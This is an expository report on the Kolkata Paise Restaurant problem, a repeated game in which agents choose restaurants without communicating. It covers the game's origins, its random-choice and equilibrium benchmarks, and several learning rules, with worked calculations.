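# The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem

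## The game, where it came from and how an outcome is scored

The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem is a repeated game about sharing resources without communicating. Every evening, a large number of agents each choose a restaurant at the same time, and each restaurant has one meal to serve. There are usually exactly as many restaurants as agents, so everybody could eat. But several agents tend to choose the same restaurant, where only one of them eats, while a meal goes to waste somewhere else. Researchers want to know what simple strategy, followed by each agent separately, would bring the crowd close to one agent per restaurant, and how many evenings that would take.

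The game came out of econophysics, which applies the methods of statistical physics to economic questions. Bikas K. Chakrabarti, a physicist at the Saha Institute of Nuclear Physics in Kolkata, proposed the first version in 2007. Papers on the game mostly assume a very large number of agents, give every agent the same probabilistic rule and report averages, much as physicists do for a gas.

### The eateries

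The problem takes its name from real restaurants. According to Live History India's *Kolkata's Pice Hotels*, a pice was a coin worth 1/64 of a rupee, and in the early twentieth century "pice hotels" sold plain, home-style meals very cheaply to migrants who had come to the city for work. "Paise" is the plural of paisa, the same coin. A writer in Outlook Traveller's *Kolkata's Pice Hotels, Where History Meets Authentic Bengali Food* remembers the benches being packed at lunchtime in their student days.

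The game comes from that lunchtime crowd. Chakrabarti and Sinha (2021) write in *Development of Econophysics* that labourers walked to these restaurants to save the fare. Each restaurant cooked only a few cheap meals a day, and when several groups arrived at once, only one ate. The others had no time to walk to another restaurant and still get back to work, and without mobile phones the groups could not agree beforehand who would go where. Everyone also knew which restaurants served tastier food at the same price, so people tended to choose the same few. Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010), in *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem*, describe a more serious parallel in which patients pass over their local hospital for a better-regarded one elsewhere, so that some go untreated while beds stand empty.

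### One bar, two sides, many restaurants

The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem descends from the El Farol bar problem. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) imagines 100 people who decide separately each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is worth the trip if fewer than 60 come, and people know only how many came in past weeks. A forecast that everybody shares will be wrong, because if all expect a quiet night, all go, and if all expect a crowd, nobody goes. Arthur gave each simulated agent a set of 6, 12 or 23 simple forecasting rules, such as "same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "always 67", and each agent acted on whichever of its rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance fluctuated but averaged 60. Arthur saw this as self-organisation, but *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using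 Agent-based Models* (Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, 2013) attributes the average to the unbiased mix of rules that Arthur happened to give the agents.

Arthur recalls in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that the paper drew little notice until physicists took it up. In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem to the minority game, in which an odd number N of players each choose −1 or +1, and those on the less popular side win. A is the sum of all the choices. In the version easiest to analyse, player i, who chose aᵢ, receives −aᵢA, so the payoffs add up to −A², which is never positive. The group therefore loses more the further A is from zero. If everybody tosses a coin, A² averages N.

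*Kolkata Restaurant Problem as a generalised El Farol Bar Problem* (Chakrabarti, 2007) extends the El Farol problem from one bar to many, but its model is not yet the game that people now study. Each restaurant has its own crowd limit, and the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the crowd exceeds a restaurant's limit, everyone there stays away for the next T evenings and spreads out equally over the remaining restaurants, which can push some of those over their limits too. With a long T and an initial crowd of p per restaurant, the share of restaurants still in favour, U, changes from step to step by U′ = 1 − p/U. It settles at ½ + √(¼ − p) as long as p is at most ¼. Above ¼, restaurants keep failing until all of them are empty. Chakrabarti was interested in stock markets, where large price movements follow the same inverse cubic law as the sizes of these cascades.

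The labourer with one chance at one plate arrived two years later. Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2009), in *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization*, cut each restaurant down to a single customer and dropped the tolerances and the boycotts. The rules, which most later work keeps, are these:

1. There are N agents and N restaurants. Some studies have λN agents instead; λ is 1 unless stated otherwise.
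2. Every evening each agent goes to exactly one restaurant. All meals cost the same, so money plays no part, and nobody stays at home.
3. The agents choose simultaneously and cannot consult one another first.
4. Each restaurant serves one agent. If more arrive, a random draw among them decides who eats.
5. An agent who loses the draw goes without until the next evening.
6. The same agents face the same restaurants again the next evening, and may use what they have learned.

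In the 2009 paper, all agents rank the restaurants in the same order. A meal at the restaurant ranked k is worth uₖ to any agent, so if n agents choose it, each has an expected payoff of uₖ/n. Many later papers on learning rules treat all restaurants as equally good, which makes it much easier for a served agent to keep returning to the same one.

In the minority game, players choose between two sides, and more than half of them must lose every round. In the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, N agents choose among N restaurants, so nobody has to lose. Agents who do lose also learn less, because a loser in the minority game knows the winners were on the other side, while an agent who meets a crowd at one restaurant out of a thousand learns almost nothing about which others had a meal available.

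Random choice also comes closer to the best possible outcome in a large minority game than in the restaurant game. If 10,001 players of the minority game toss coins, the two sides typically differ by about 80, so roughly 4,960 players win out of a possible 5,000. The shortfall is under 1% and shrinks as N grows. In the restaurant game, the average crowd is one agent and the random scatter around that average is also about one, so random choice leaves some 37% of restaurants empty whether N is a thousand or a million. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the two families by whether the number of choices grows with the population, as it does in the Kolkata game, or stays fixed, as it does in minority games with several choices.

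### One evening, and two rules for a collision

Suppose four agents, A to D, choose among four restaurants whose meals are worth 8, 7, 6 and 5. A and B both choose the best restaurant, C chooses the second best, and D chooses the worst because it expects the better ones to be crowded.

| Restaurant | Worth of the meal | Who comes | One-served rule | All-fail rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | A and B | A or B eats | Nobody eats |
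| 2 | 7 | C | C eats | C eats |
| 3 | 6 | Nobody | Meal goes to waste | Meal goes to waste |
| 4 | 5 | D | D eats | D eats |
| Agents fed | | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

A and B each have an expected payoff of 4 from the draw. Either would have received 6 by going alone to restaurant 3, but if both had gone there, they would have competed there instead. The four agents can choose restaurants in 4⁴ = 256 ways, of which 24 put every agent at a different restaurant. The chance of this falls quickly as the game grows. With 20 agents choosing at random among 20 restaurants, it happens on about one evening in 43 million.

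Researchers use the name for both games in the last two columns of the table. The 2009 paper and most of its successors use the one-served rule, under which one of the agents who arrive at a restaurant always eats. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) describes the Kolkata game with the all-fail rule, under which nobody eats if two or more arrive. Only restaurants with exactly one visitor then count, so choosing at random scores 1/e, about 37%, instead of the usual 63%.

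The two scales are easy to mix up. Polenakis and colleagues say that learning raises the score to between 0.5 and 0.8, but Ghosh and colleagues reached 0.8 under the one-served rule. In their rough breakdown of that result, 60% of restaurants have one agent, 20% have two and 20% are vacant. The same arrivals would score about 0.6 under the all-fail rule.

Which rule fits depends on what the agents are competing for. The one-served rule fits a plate of food or a hospital bed, because someone gets it. The all-fail rule fits two cars that swerve into the same lane, because both crash. Santos-Lang and Homan (2025) give the car example in *MAD Chairs*, where they study an all-fail game of that name with more players than chairs. They argue that all-fail is the deeper game, because a random draw works only if everyone accepts the result, and real players can refuse. That seems right for contests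 over power but less convincing at a lunch counter, where the cook hands the plate to someone. The rest of this report uses the one-served rule unless otherwise stated.

### What makes a decision rule good

Nearly every paper leads with utilisation, f, the fraction of restaurants that get at least one customer on an evening. With λ = 1 it is also the fraction of agents who eat. The usual benchmarks are 63%, from blind choice, and 100%, from a planner who assigns the places. When λ is not 1, f differs from the fraction of agents who eat. Fifty agents who spread perfectly over 100 restaurants all eat, yet f is 0.5; with 200 agents, f can reach 1 while half of them do not eat. Utilisation also ignores quality, so an empty restaurant at the top of the ranking lowers f by the same amount as one at the bottom.

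Settling time, τ, is the number of evenings before f reaches its long-run level and then only fluctuates around it. The main concern is how τ grows with N. In *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence*, Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti (2023) look for a τ that does not depend on N at all. A rule that needs as many evenings as there are restaurants would take about 27 years to settle with 10,000 of them. τ is zero for a planner and also for blind choice, which involves no learning.

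Utilisation is an average, so the evenness of the agents' shares has to be measured separately. At f = 0.8, every agent may miss one dinner in five, or a fifth of the agents may never eat. Santos-Lang and Homan compare two strategies for three players and two chairs. Under what they call the caste strategy, the top-ranked player always has one chair alone and the other two always collide at the other. Under turn-taking, the three players rotate through these positions. One player wins each round under either strategy, so utilisation is the same. Few papers on the Kolkata game measure evenness, but Biswas and colleagues followed 50 individual agents under one learning rule from the first evening until everyone had a place. The unluckiest finished at most about 15 percentage points short of a perfect record.

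A rule can also be judged by whether an agent gains by departing from it while the others follow it. If no agent does, the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the four agents above have spread out, one to a restaurant, and D, whose meal is worth 5, considers joining A at restaurant 1, where the meal is worth 8. An even chance of that meal is worth 4 on average, so D stays. If D's meal were worth only 3, D would gain by moving under the one-served rule, but not under the all-fail rule, where D would get nothing. Chakrabarti and colleagues exclude the case where moving brings a gain by assuming that the worst meal is worth more than half the best.

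That settles a single evening. Over many evenings, D may well tire of the worst restaurant. If the agents take turns instead, Ghosh and colleagues note that a short-sighted agent who has just eaten at the best restaurant will see little reason to go to the worst one next. Much of the literature does not apply this test. Chakrabarti and colleagues say they are studying the statistics of utilisation, not looking for rules that would survive once agents began to drop the ones that served them badly. A high f in such a paper is the utilisation that would result if every agent followed the rule.

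### What the agents are allowed to know

Rules also differ in the information they need, and comparing two values of f means little without knowing what information each rule uses. Suppose B lost the draw on the evening in the table. Under a rule that uses no information, B picks blindly again. Under a rule that uses only an agent's own success or failure, B can move to another restaurant while the agents who ate return to the same ones. Under a rule that uses the size of the crowd at B's own restaurant, B can respond differently to a crowd of two than to a crowd of twenty.

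At the top level, every agent sees how many agents went to each restaurant, here 2, 1, 0 and 1. All four therefore know that restaurant 3 was empty, and D would prefer a meal worth 6 there to one worth 5. The counts don't show who went where or where anyone plans to go next, so all four agents may choose restaurant 3.

Ghosh and colleagues and the 2009 paper both give their agents the full record of past crowds, while the learning rules that Biswas and colleagues test use only the previous day's crowd at the restaurant the agent visited. A rule may not use all the information its agents have. The rule behind the 0.8 of Ghosh and colleagues, for example, uses only the crowd at the agent's own restaurant. Anyone who applies the game to a real system should check early which information the rule needs, because a labourer can count the people at one restaurant for free, but somebody has to collect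 and publish the counts for a whole city.

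## Reference values: central assignment, random choice and equilibrium

An organiser who could publish crowd counts for a whole city could probably also tell each agent where to eat. Ghosh and colleagues describe a simple scheme in which the organiser queues the agents and sends the first to the restaurant of rank 1, the second to rank 2, and so on. Each evening after that, every agent moves on by one rank, and the agent at the last restaurant goes to the first. No two agents are ever sent to the same restaurant on the same evening, so f = 1 from the first evening. After N evenings each agent has eaten once at every restaurant. With the four meals of the earlier example, worth 8, 7, 6 and 5, each agent averages 6.5 an evening. No scheme can raise that average for everyone, because the four meals together are worth only 26.

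Central assignment needs a complete list of agents, an instruction to each on the first day, and agents who follow their instructions from then on. Chakraborti and colleagues call it dictatorship and consider the communication it requires quite unrealistic. That seems right for labourers on foot, but less so for a taxi firm that can radio its drivers. Agents might also keep up such a rotation by themselves if each was willing to leave the best restaurant for a worse one.

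### Random choice

Now suppose that there is no planner, and that each agent picks any of the N restaurants with equal probability and remembers nothing. The average utilisation follows in a few steps:

1. A given agent picks a given restaurant with probability 1/N, and so misses it with probability 1 − 1/N.
2. The agents choose independently, so all N of them miss that restaurant with probability (1 − 1/N)^N.
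3. The restaurant therefore gets at least one customer with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N.
4. This holds for every restaurant, so it is also the average fraction of restaurants with a customer. Averages add up even though the restaurants are not independent of one another.

This gives 0.75 for two agents and two restaurants, 0.651 for ten of each and 0.632 for a thousand of each. As N grows, (1 − 1/N)^N approaches 1/e, or 0.368, so f approaches 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. The excess over this limit is about 0.18/N, which is only about 0.002 at N = 100.

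When λN agents choose at random among N restaurants, the number of agents at a given restaurant follows a binomial distribution. For large N this becomes a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly m agents is λ^m e^(−λ)/m!. At λ = 1, about 37% of restaurants get nobody, 37% get one agent, 18% get two, 6% get three and 2% get four or more. The m = 0 term is the fraction of vacant restaurants, so the fraction occupied is f = 1 − e^(−λ), and the fraction of agents who eat is f/λ.

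| Agents per restaurant, λ | f, random choice | f, central assignment | Agents who eat, random choice | Agents who eat, central assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 79% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1 | 43% | 50% |

Random choice does worst relative to the planner at λ = 1, the standard game. With half as many agents, collisions are less common because there are more spare restaurants, and with twice as many, few restaurants stay empty. A utilisation of 0.45 would be poor at λ = 1 but very good at λ = 0.5, where the planner can reach only 0.5.

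The score of 1/e under the all-fail rule is the Poisson term for m = 1, λe^(−λ), at λ = 1. It is easy to misread because 1/e, or about 36.8%, is also the share of agents who get no food under the one-served rule.

The value 0.632 assumes that any number of agents can queue at one restaurant. Chakrabarti and colleagues tried a version in which agents arrive one after another, and those who find a full queue look elsewhere the same evening. If each queue holds only one agent, everybody eats. If it holds two, f drops to 0.68, and with longer queues it falls towards 0.63. Allowing a second agent to queue removes most of the benefit, because that agent stops looking for a vacant restaurant.

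Random choice also gives a reference value for fairness. Every agent has the same 63% chance of eating each evening, whatever happened the evening before. Over 100 evenings an agent eats 63 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so roughly 95% of agents eat between 54 and 72 times. If a learning rule reaches a utilization of 0.8 but some agents eat only 50 times in 100 evenings, those agents are worse off than if everyone had chosen at random.

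If all agents follow the same memoryless rule, choosing uniformly at random fills the most restaurants on average. Suppose that every agent goes to restaurant k with probability pₖ. Then that restaurant has a customer with probability 1 − (1 − pₖ)^N, which rises more and more slowly as pₖ increases. Moving some probability from a more popular restaurant to a less popular one therefore increases the expected number of restaurants filled, until all the probabilities are equal. When Ghosh and colleagues made agents favour restaurants in proportion to their place in the ranking, utilisation fell from 0.632 to a little under 0.6. A rule that does better than 0.632 has to make agents behave differently from one another, and without a planner they can differ only in what happened to them on earlier evenings.

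### How far one evening strays from the average

Simulated values of f vary by chance around 0.632, so comparing rules requires knowing how large that variation is. The same problem arises in card shuffling. If someone repeatedly pulls a random card from a pack and puts it on top, the number of different cards moved after r pulls has the same distribution as the number of restaurants with a customer after r agents have chosen. Restating classical results, Clay (2026), in *On the statistics of random-to-top shuffles*, gives the variance of that number as approximately N[e^(−λ) − (1 + λ)e^(−2λ)] and notes that the distribution is approximately normal when N is large.

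At λ = 1 the bracket is 0.097. Taking the square root and dividing by N gives f a standard deviation of 0.312/√N, which is 0.031 for a hundred restaurants and 0.0099 for a thousand. Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated a thousand agents for a million evenings and found that f followed the expected bell curve around 0.63. On about 95% of such evenings, f is between 0.61 and 0.65.

An agent who does not choose one restaurant must choose another, so a vacancy at one makes a vacancy elsewhere slightly less likely. Treating the restaurants as N independent trials, each with a 63% chance of being occupied, ignores this dependence and gives a standard deviation of 0.48/√N, which is more than 50% too large.

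With a thousand agents, a rule that scores 0.65 on a single evening could easily be no better than random choice. If it averages 0.65 over a hundred evenings, the difference is real, because under random choice the evenings are independent and the standard deviation of that average is only 0.001. Random choice is also a good test of a new simulation program, which should reproduce both the average of 0.632 and the scatter.

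### How rare a perfect evening is

If N agents each choose one of N restaurants, there are N^N possible outcomes. An outcome is efficient if everybody eats, which requires every agent to choose a different restaurant. The first agent then has N choices, the second has N − 1, and so on, so N! outcomes are efficient.

For N = 3 there are 27 outcomes. All three agents eat in 6 of them, two eat in 18, and only one eats in the 3 where all choose the same restaurant. The average is (6 × 3 + 18 × 2 + 3 × 1)/27 = 19/9, or 2.11 agents, which is about 70% of them and agrees with the formula.

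When N = 10, only 0.036% of the possible outcomes are efficient (3,628,800 out of ten billion). If the ten agents chose at random every evening, they would all eat about once every seven and a half years, on average. Six or seven would eat on 70% of evenings, eight or more on 15%, and five or fewer on the other 15%.

| N | Average f | Standard deviation of f | Chance that everyone eats |
|---|---|---|---|
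| 2 | 0.750 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.704 | 0.19 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.10 | 0.036% |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.031 | 9 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.0099 | 4 × 10⁻⁴³³ |

Chakrabarti and colleagues give the efficient fraction as e^(−N). This has the right exponential rate but omits a factor of √(2πN), so at N = 10 it is about eight times too small. The error doesn't affect their argument, which requires only that a large crowd will never reach a perfect allocation by chance.

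### One evening as a game

Agents spread one to a restaurant have no reason to move if half the value of the best meal is less than the value of the worst. This is why agent D stayed at the worst restaurant in the earlier example. Chakrabarti and colleagues assume this condition in the one-evening game, in which each of n agents at restaurant k expects uₖ/n. If the best meal is worth b and the worst w, the condition is b < 2w.

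A Nash equilibrium is pure if no agent chooses at random. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that in this game the pure Nash equilibria are exactly the efficient outcomes.

In an efficient outcome, each restaurant has one agent, and every agent gets a meal worth at least w. An agent who moves must join another agent and then expects at most b/2, which is less than w because b is less than 2w. Moving therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff, so every efficient outcome is an equilibrium.

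In any inefficient outcome, at least one restaurant has two or more agents, and since there are as many restaurants as agents, at least one other restaurant is vacant. An agent at the crowded restaurant expects at most b/2. By moving to the vacant one, it would be certain of a meal worth at least w, which is more than b/2. So no inefficient outcome is an equilibrium, which completes the proof.

The assumption about b and w matters. If D's meal is worth only 3, then in every pure equilibrium two agents compete for the best meal, one agent eats each of the next two, and the meal worth 3 goes to waste, so f is 0.75. The assumption is plausible for lunches at the same price that differ a little in taste, but doubtful for hospitals. It is unnecessary under the all-fail rule, where nobody gains by joining someone else and an agent in a crowd gains by moving to any vacant restaurant, so the pure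 equilibria are the efficient outcomes whatever the meals are worth.

### Why these equilibria help nobody to choose

The same outcomes are both efficient and equilibria, but there are N! of them, and an agent has to choose without knowing which one the others have in mind. With ten agents, there are 3,628,800. A particular agent eats at each restaurant in a tenth of them, so knowing that everyone intends to play some efficient equilibrium gives it no reason to choose one restaurant over another. If each agent picks one of these equilibria at random and plays its own part, the result is random choice, and on average 35% of the ten go hungry.

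Games like this, in which players do well by choosing differently, are called anti-coordination games. *Multi-Group Dynamics with Tolerant Switching in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Harlalka and Griffin, 2025) places the Kolkata problem in this class alongside Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Chicken has two pure equilibria, and each driver prefers a different one. Similarly, all efficient outcomes of the restaurant game have the same total payoff, but each agent prefers one in which it gets the best meal.

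A small group playing repeatedly could settle on one arrangement and punish anyone who broke it. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept this for small groups but rule it out for large N, where agents cannot rely on what particular others will do. Wright, Kircher and colleagues (2017) similarly note in *Directed Search*, a survey of models in which buyers choose which seller to visit, that pure strategies take a lot of coordination, which may be reasonable for two buyers and two sellers but is less so in a large market. For the same reason, Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, exclude pure equilibria and consider only symmetric ones, where all players use the same probabilities.

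That is a sensible way to treat agents with no history. After a few evenings the agents are no longer alike, because one of them ate at restaurant 7 yesterday and another went there and got nothing. A rule that uses these differences can lead the agents into one of the N! arrangements without anyone choosing it. The symmetric equilibrium describes what selfish agents do before they have any such experience.

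### The symmetric equilibrium

Let every agent go to restaurant k with probability pₖ. The restaurant then receives Npₖ visits on average, and it serves a meal with probability 1 − (1 − pₖ)^N. Dividing meals by visits gives a visitor's chance of eating:

[1 − (1 − pₖ)^N] / (Npₖ)

An agent's expected payoff from going to restaurant k is this probability times uₖ. In equilibrium, the expected payoff must have the same value, V, at every restaurant that agents use, because if it were higher at one, each agent would want to go there every time. If nobody uses restaurant k, uₖ must be at most V, or an agent could gain by going there alone.

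The chance of eating falls steadily as pₖ rises, from nearly 1 when others hardly ever come to 1/N when everyone always does. So for any V, there is only one suitable probability for each restaurant. The equilibrium can be found by guessing V and adding up the resulting probabilities. The sum falls as V rises, so a sum above 1 means V was too low, and a sum below 1 means it was too high. Only one V gives a sum of exactly 1, so there is only one symmetric equilibrium. Collet and Korman point out that ecologists know it as the ideal free distribution, which describes how animals spread over unequally rich patches of food.

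If all the restaurants are equally good, the equilibrium is for each agent to choose among them at random with equal probability. No agent then has a reason to choose differently, since the chance of being served is 63% at every restaurant.

When the restaurants differ, selfish agents do worse than that. Suppose two agents choose between two restaurants with meals worth 3 and 2, and each goes to the better one with probability p. If both choose the same restaurant, each has a 1/2 chance of eating, so the expected value is 3(1 − p/2) at the better restaurant and 2(1 − (1 − p)/2), or 1 + p, at the other. In equilibrium these are equal, so p = 0.8 and each agent expects 1.8. The agents choose different restaurants with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so on average 1.32 of the two eat, or 66%.

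| Arrangement | Chance of going to the better restaurant | Agents who eat | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central assignment, taking turns | Alternate evenings | 100% | 2.5 |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 75% | 1.875 |
| Shared probability with the highest payoff | 0.6 | 74% | 1.9 |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 0.8 | 66% | 1.8 |

Both agents would be better off tossing a coin than playing the equilibrium. But coin tossing is not stable, because an agent who knows the other is tossing a coin expects 2.25 from the better restaurant and 1.5 from the worse one, and so will always go to the better one.

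The same holds for the four restaurants worth 8, 7, 6 and 5. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent visits them with probabilities of about 0.40, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.09. Each expects 4.38, and 64% of the agents eat. Random choice would feed 68% and give each agent 4.44, and the planner's rotation gives each 6.5. So when restaurants are ranked, selfish beginners would not choose at random, and a rule that only matches random choice may already improve on what they would do.

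In the symmetric equilibrium, some restaurants may get no visitors. Suppose there are very many restaurants, all worth u except one worth 0.6u. Agents at the ordinary restaurants expect 0.632u each, so nobody gains by switching to the poor one, where a lone visitor would be certain to eat but would get only 0.6u. The poor restaurant therefore stays empty every evening, although every pure equilibrium fills it because b < 2w.

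Collet and Korman looked for a payoff rule that would correct this crowding. They score a group by the total value of the sites that at least one member visits, and compare all rules that multiply a site's value by a factor depending only on the number of players there. They found that only the all-fail payoff, which gives colliding players nothing, has a symmetric equilibrium that always achieves the highest score possible when all players use the same probabilities. In the example with meals worth 3 and 2, the expected all-fail payoffs, 3(1 − p) and 2p, are equal at p = 0.6, which is the best shared probability in the table.

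Collet and Korman's result would work badly as a way to run restaurants. Only 48% of the agents would eat, and the average payoff would drop to 1.2, because Collet and Korman count a site as covered even when two players collide there and both get nothing. Their result fits cases where the group benefits from a visited site whatever the visitors receive. One of their examples is a research foundation that wants scientists to spread over many topics.

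They also show that, whatever the values, the best shared probabilities achieve more than 63% of the planner's total, since choosing at random among the N best sites already achieves that much. They cite earlier work showing that selfish players who split the value of a site, as in the Kolkata game, are guaranteed at least half of the planner's total. The two-restaurant equilibrium yields 3.6 out of a possible 5, well above half.

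### The same loss in markets

Economists reached the same formula by modelling shopping. In *Pricing and Matching with Frictions*, Burdett, Shi and Wright (2001) model buyers who each want one unit of a good and sellers who have one or more units for sale. The sellers post prices, then the buyers choose where to go. In the symmetric equilibrium, similar sellers post the same price and buyers pick among them at random, so some sellers get more buyers than they can supply while others get none. If every seller has a single unit, the expected number of sales equals the expected number of occupied restaurants under random choice. Wright and colleagues call the formula "urn-ball", after the textbook problem of throwing balls into urns, and note that economists have used it at least since Butters (1977) and Hall (1979).

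Two buyers and two sellers make 1.5 sales on average, the same 75% as in the restaurant game. Burdett and colleagues found that the number of matches has decreasing returns in a small market, so doubling the buyers and sellers less than doubles the sales. Four of each make 2.73 sales on average, against 3 for two separate markets with two of each. As the market grows, the share of sellers who make a sale falls from 0.75 towards 0.632, as f does in the restaurant game.

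Prices do not remove the loss. A seller who charges less attracts buyers with a higher probability, which holds prices down. In a large market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the price settles about 42% of the way from the seller's cost to the buyer's valuation. But all sellers end up charging the same price, so buyers again choose at random and 37% of sellers sell nothing. Buyers may even prefer this to coordination. With two buyers and two sellers, there is a perfectly coordinated equilibrium in which each seller charges the buyer's full valuation, so buyers gain nothing. The uncoordinated equilibrium gives each buyer three-eighths of the difference between valuation and cost. Agents in the Kolkata game cannot benefit from lower prices in this way, because the price of a meal is fixed.

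The formula is an exact baseline for models that specify blind, simultaneous choice, but it describes real labour markets less well. Wright and colleagues report that urn-ball functions can fit data poorly, and many economists use a more general relation between the numbers of searchers and matches.

When agents and restaurants differ in number, how many meals are eaten depends on which side chooses. With two agents for every restaurant, 86% of the meals are eaten if the agents pick restaurants at random. If each restaurant instead sends its one meal to an agent picked at random, some agents receive more than one but can eat only one, so only 79% of the meals are eaten. Wright and colleagues cite the general result that more matches form when the more numerous side searches.

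## Choosing a rule when every agent sees all of yesterday's crowds

Random choice fills 63% of the restaurants when the agents know nothing about the evening before. Suppose instead that every agent can see how many agents went to each restaurant yesterday, and remembers where it went and whether it ate. Several sensible-looking rules that use this information fill fewer restaurants than random choice does. One very simple rule fills every restaurant, which takes about a week with a thousand agents.

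### Rules that do no better than random choice

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested a rule that rewards success with ambition. An agent who ate yesterday goes to the best restaurant tonight, and an agent who went hungry picks one of the others at random. If a fraction f ate yesterday, fN agents now arrive at the best restaurant and only one of them eats. The other (1 − f)N agents spread at random over practically all N restaurants. This is random choice with λ = 1 − f, so tonight's utilisation is 1 − e^(−(1 − f)). Starting from 0.63, f moves to 0.31, 0.50, 0.39 and so on, and settles where

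f = 1 − e^(−(1 − f))

which gives 0.43. On a typical evening, 43% of the agents are competing for a single meal.

In a more gradual version, successful agents move up the ranking. An agent who ate at rank k picks at random among the restaurants ranked above k, and an agent who went hungry there picks from rank k and everything below it. Chakrabarti and colleagues put the long-run utilisation f at about 0.5, but their argument is thin. They point out that the opposite rule (down after success, up after failure) is the same game with the ranking reversed, and conclude that f = 1 − f. The symmetry implies that the two rules fill equally many restaurants, but not that the two fractions add up to one. Anyone programming this rule also has to decide what the agent who ate at the best restaurant does next, since nothing ranks above it.

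Avoiding crowds sounds more promising. Under strict crowd avoidance, every agent chooses at random among the restaurants that stood vacant yesterday, including agents who ate alone. Ghosh, Chakrabarti and Chakrabarti (2009), in *Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem in Some Uniform Learning Strategy Limits*, simulated this with 1,000 agents for a million evenings and found an average f of about 0.46. If a fraction f of the restaurants had customers yesterday, all N agents crowd into the other N(1 − f) tonight, so the average crowd there is 1/(1 − f). Every restaurant that had a customer yesterday now stands empty. The long-run value therefore satisfies

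(1 − f)[1 − e^(−1/(1 − f))] = f

and the solution is 0.457. The agents do fill 84% of yesterday's vacancies, but these make up only 54% of all restaurants.

Ghosh and colleagues generalise strict avoidance with a rule in which an agent goes to restaurant k with a probability proportional to e^(−nₖ/T), where nₖ is yesterday's crowd there and a higher T makes agents less sensitive to crowds. The rule becomes strict avoidance as T approaches zero and random choice as T grows without limit. Raising T increases f from 0.46 towards 0.63, but only because agents increasingly ignore yesterday's crowds.

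Following the crowd is no better. Chakrabarti and colleagues set an agent's probability of choosing a restaurant that had q visitors yesterday to (q + r)/(N(1 + r)), where a small r means strong imitation. When N is large, tonight's crowd at that restaurant follows a Poisson distribution with mean (q + r)/(1 + r), which gives a long-run utilisation of 0.31 for r = 0.1, 0.58 for r = 1 and 0.63 for r = 9. At r = 0, a restaurant that is empty once never gets another customer, and eventually all the agents go to the same place.

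They also tried a mild form of avoidance, replacing each of these probabilities p by 1 − p and rescaling. Utilisation stayed at 0.63 for every r. With 512 restaurants and r = 1, a restaurant that had five visitors has p = 0.0059 and an empty one has p = 0.0010, so their new weights are 0.994 and 0.999, and the agents choose almost at random.

### Why a shared signal does not help

Strict avoidance, like every rule based only on crowd sizes, does not use an agent's own experience. All agents see the same record, so they all use the same set of probabilities for choosing among the restaurants. A shared set works best when every restaurant is equally likely, so in a large game no such rule can fill more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the restaurants on average.

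This argument doesn't apply to the rush to the best restaurant, because agents who ate behave differently from agents who didn't. But everyone who ate still goes to the same place, much as everybody goes to the El Farol bar when they all expect a quiet night.

Agents do worse when they copy one another. *Improving Server Utilization in a Distributed Computing Set-up with Independent Clients* (Chakrabarti and Ghosh, 2016) treats the restaurants as servers and the agents as client computers. It considers clients that repeatedly replace their choice probabilities with weighted averages of other clients' probabilities. If the averaging mixes over servers as well as clients and eventually connects everyone, all clients end up choosing each server with probability 1/N, and utilisation returns to 63%. The averaging removes any differences between the clients, which a better rule could have used.

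The same record is very useful to agents who want to meet. *Self-organization in a distributed coordination game through heuristic rules* (Agarwal, Ghosh and Chakrabarti, 2018) studied the reverse game, where each agent wants to be at the most crowded restaurant. Agents with the full record could choose at random on the first evening and all go to the most popular restaurant on the second. To make the problem harder, the paper let each agent compare its own restaurant with only one, two or three others. Among 1,000 agents, those who compared more restaurants gathered much faster, although the last stages were still slow after 10,000 evenings. This result does not show that comparing more restaurants helps agents spread out, because a common signal makes agents do the same thing, which is what the reverse game rewards.

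### Returning after a success

After one evening of random choice, a rule can treat agents differently depending on whether they ate. Under the rule that Chakrabarti and colleagues call one-period repetition, an agent who gets a meal returns to the same restaurant the next evening and tries for the best restaurant the evening after. An agent who goes hungry picks at random among the restaurants that were vacant the evening before.

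Let x be the fraction of agents who find a new restaurant on a given evening. In the long run, another x are eating where they found a meal the evening before, so the fraction who eat is f = 2x. The calculation assumes that the remaining (1 − x)N agents search only the (1 − x)N restaurants without a returning agent, and that 63.2% of these restaurants get a customer, as under random choice. Hence x = 0.632(1 − x), so x = 0.387 and f = 0.77. The simulation by Chakrabarti and colleagues, with 1,000 agents, also gave 0.77.

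That calculation doesn't match the instruction. In the calculation, agents join the search after their second meal, but under the instruction they all go to the best restaurant, where all but one go hungry. The calculation also lets the searchers use the restaurants that those agents have just given up, which yesterday's record shows as occupied. If agents follow the instruction literally, a fraction 1 − 2x of them search among an equal number of vacancies, which gives x = 0.28 and f = 0.56, worse than random choice. Anyone who wants to reproduce the 0.77 should program the search that the equation describes, as the original simulation presumably did.

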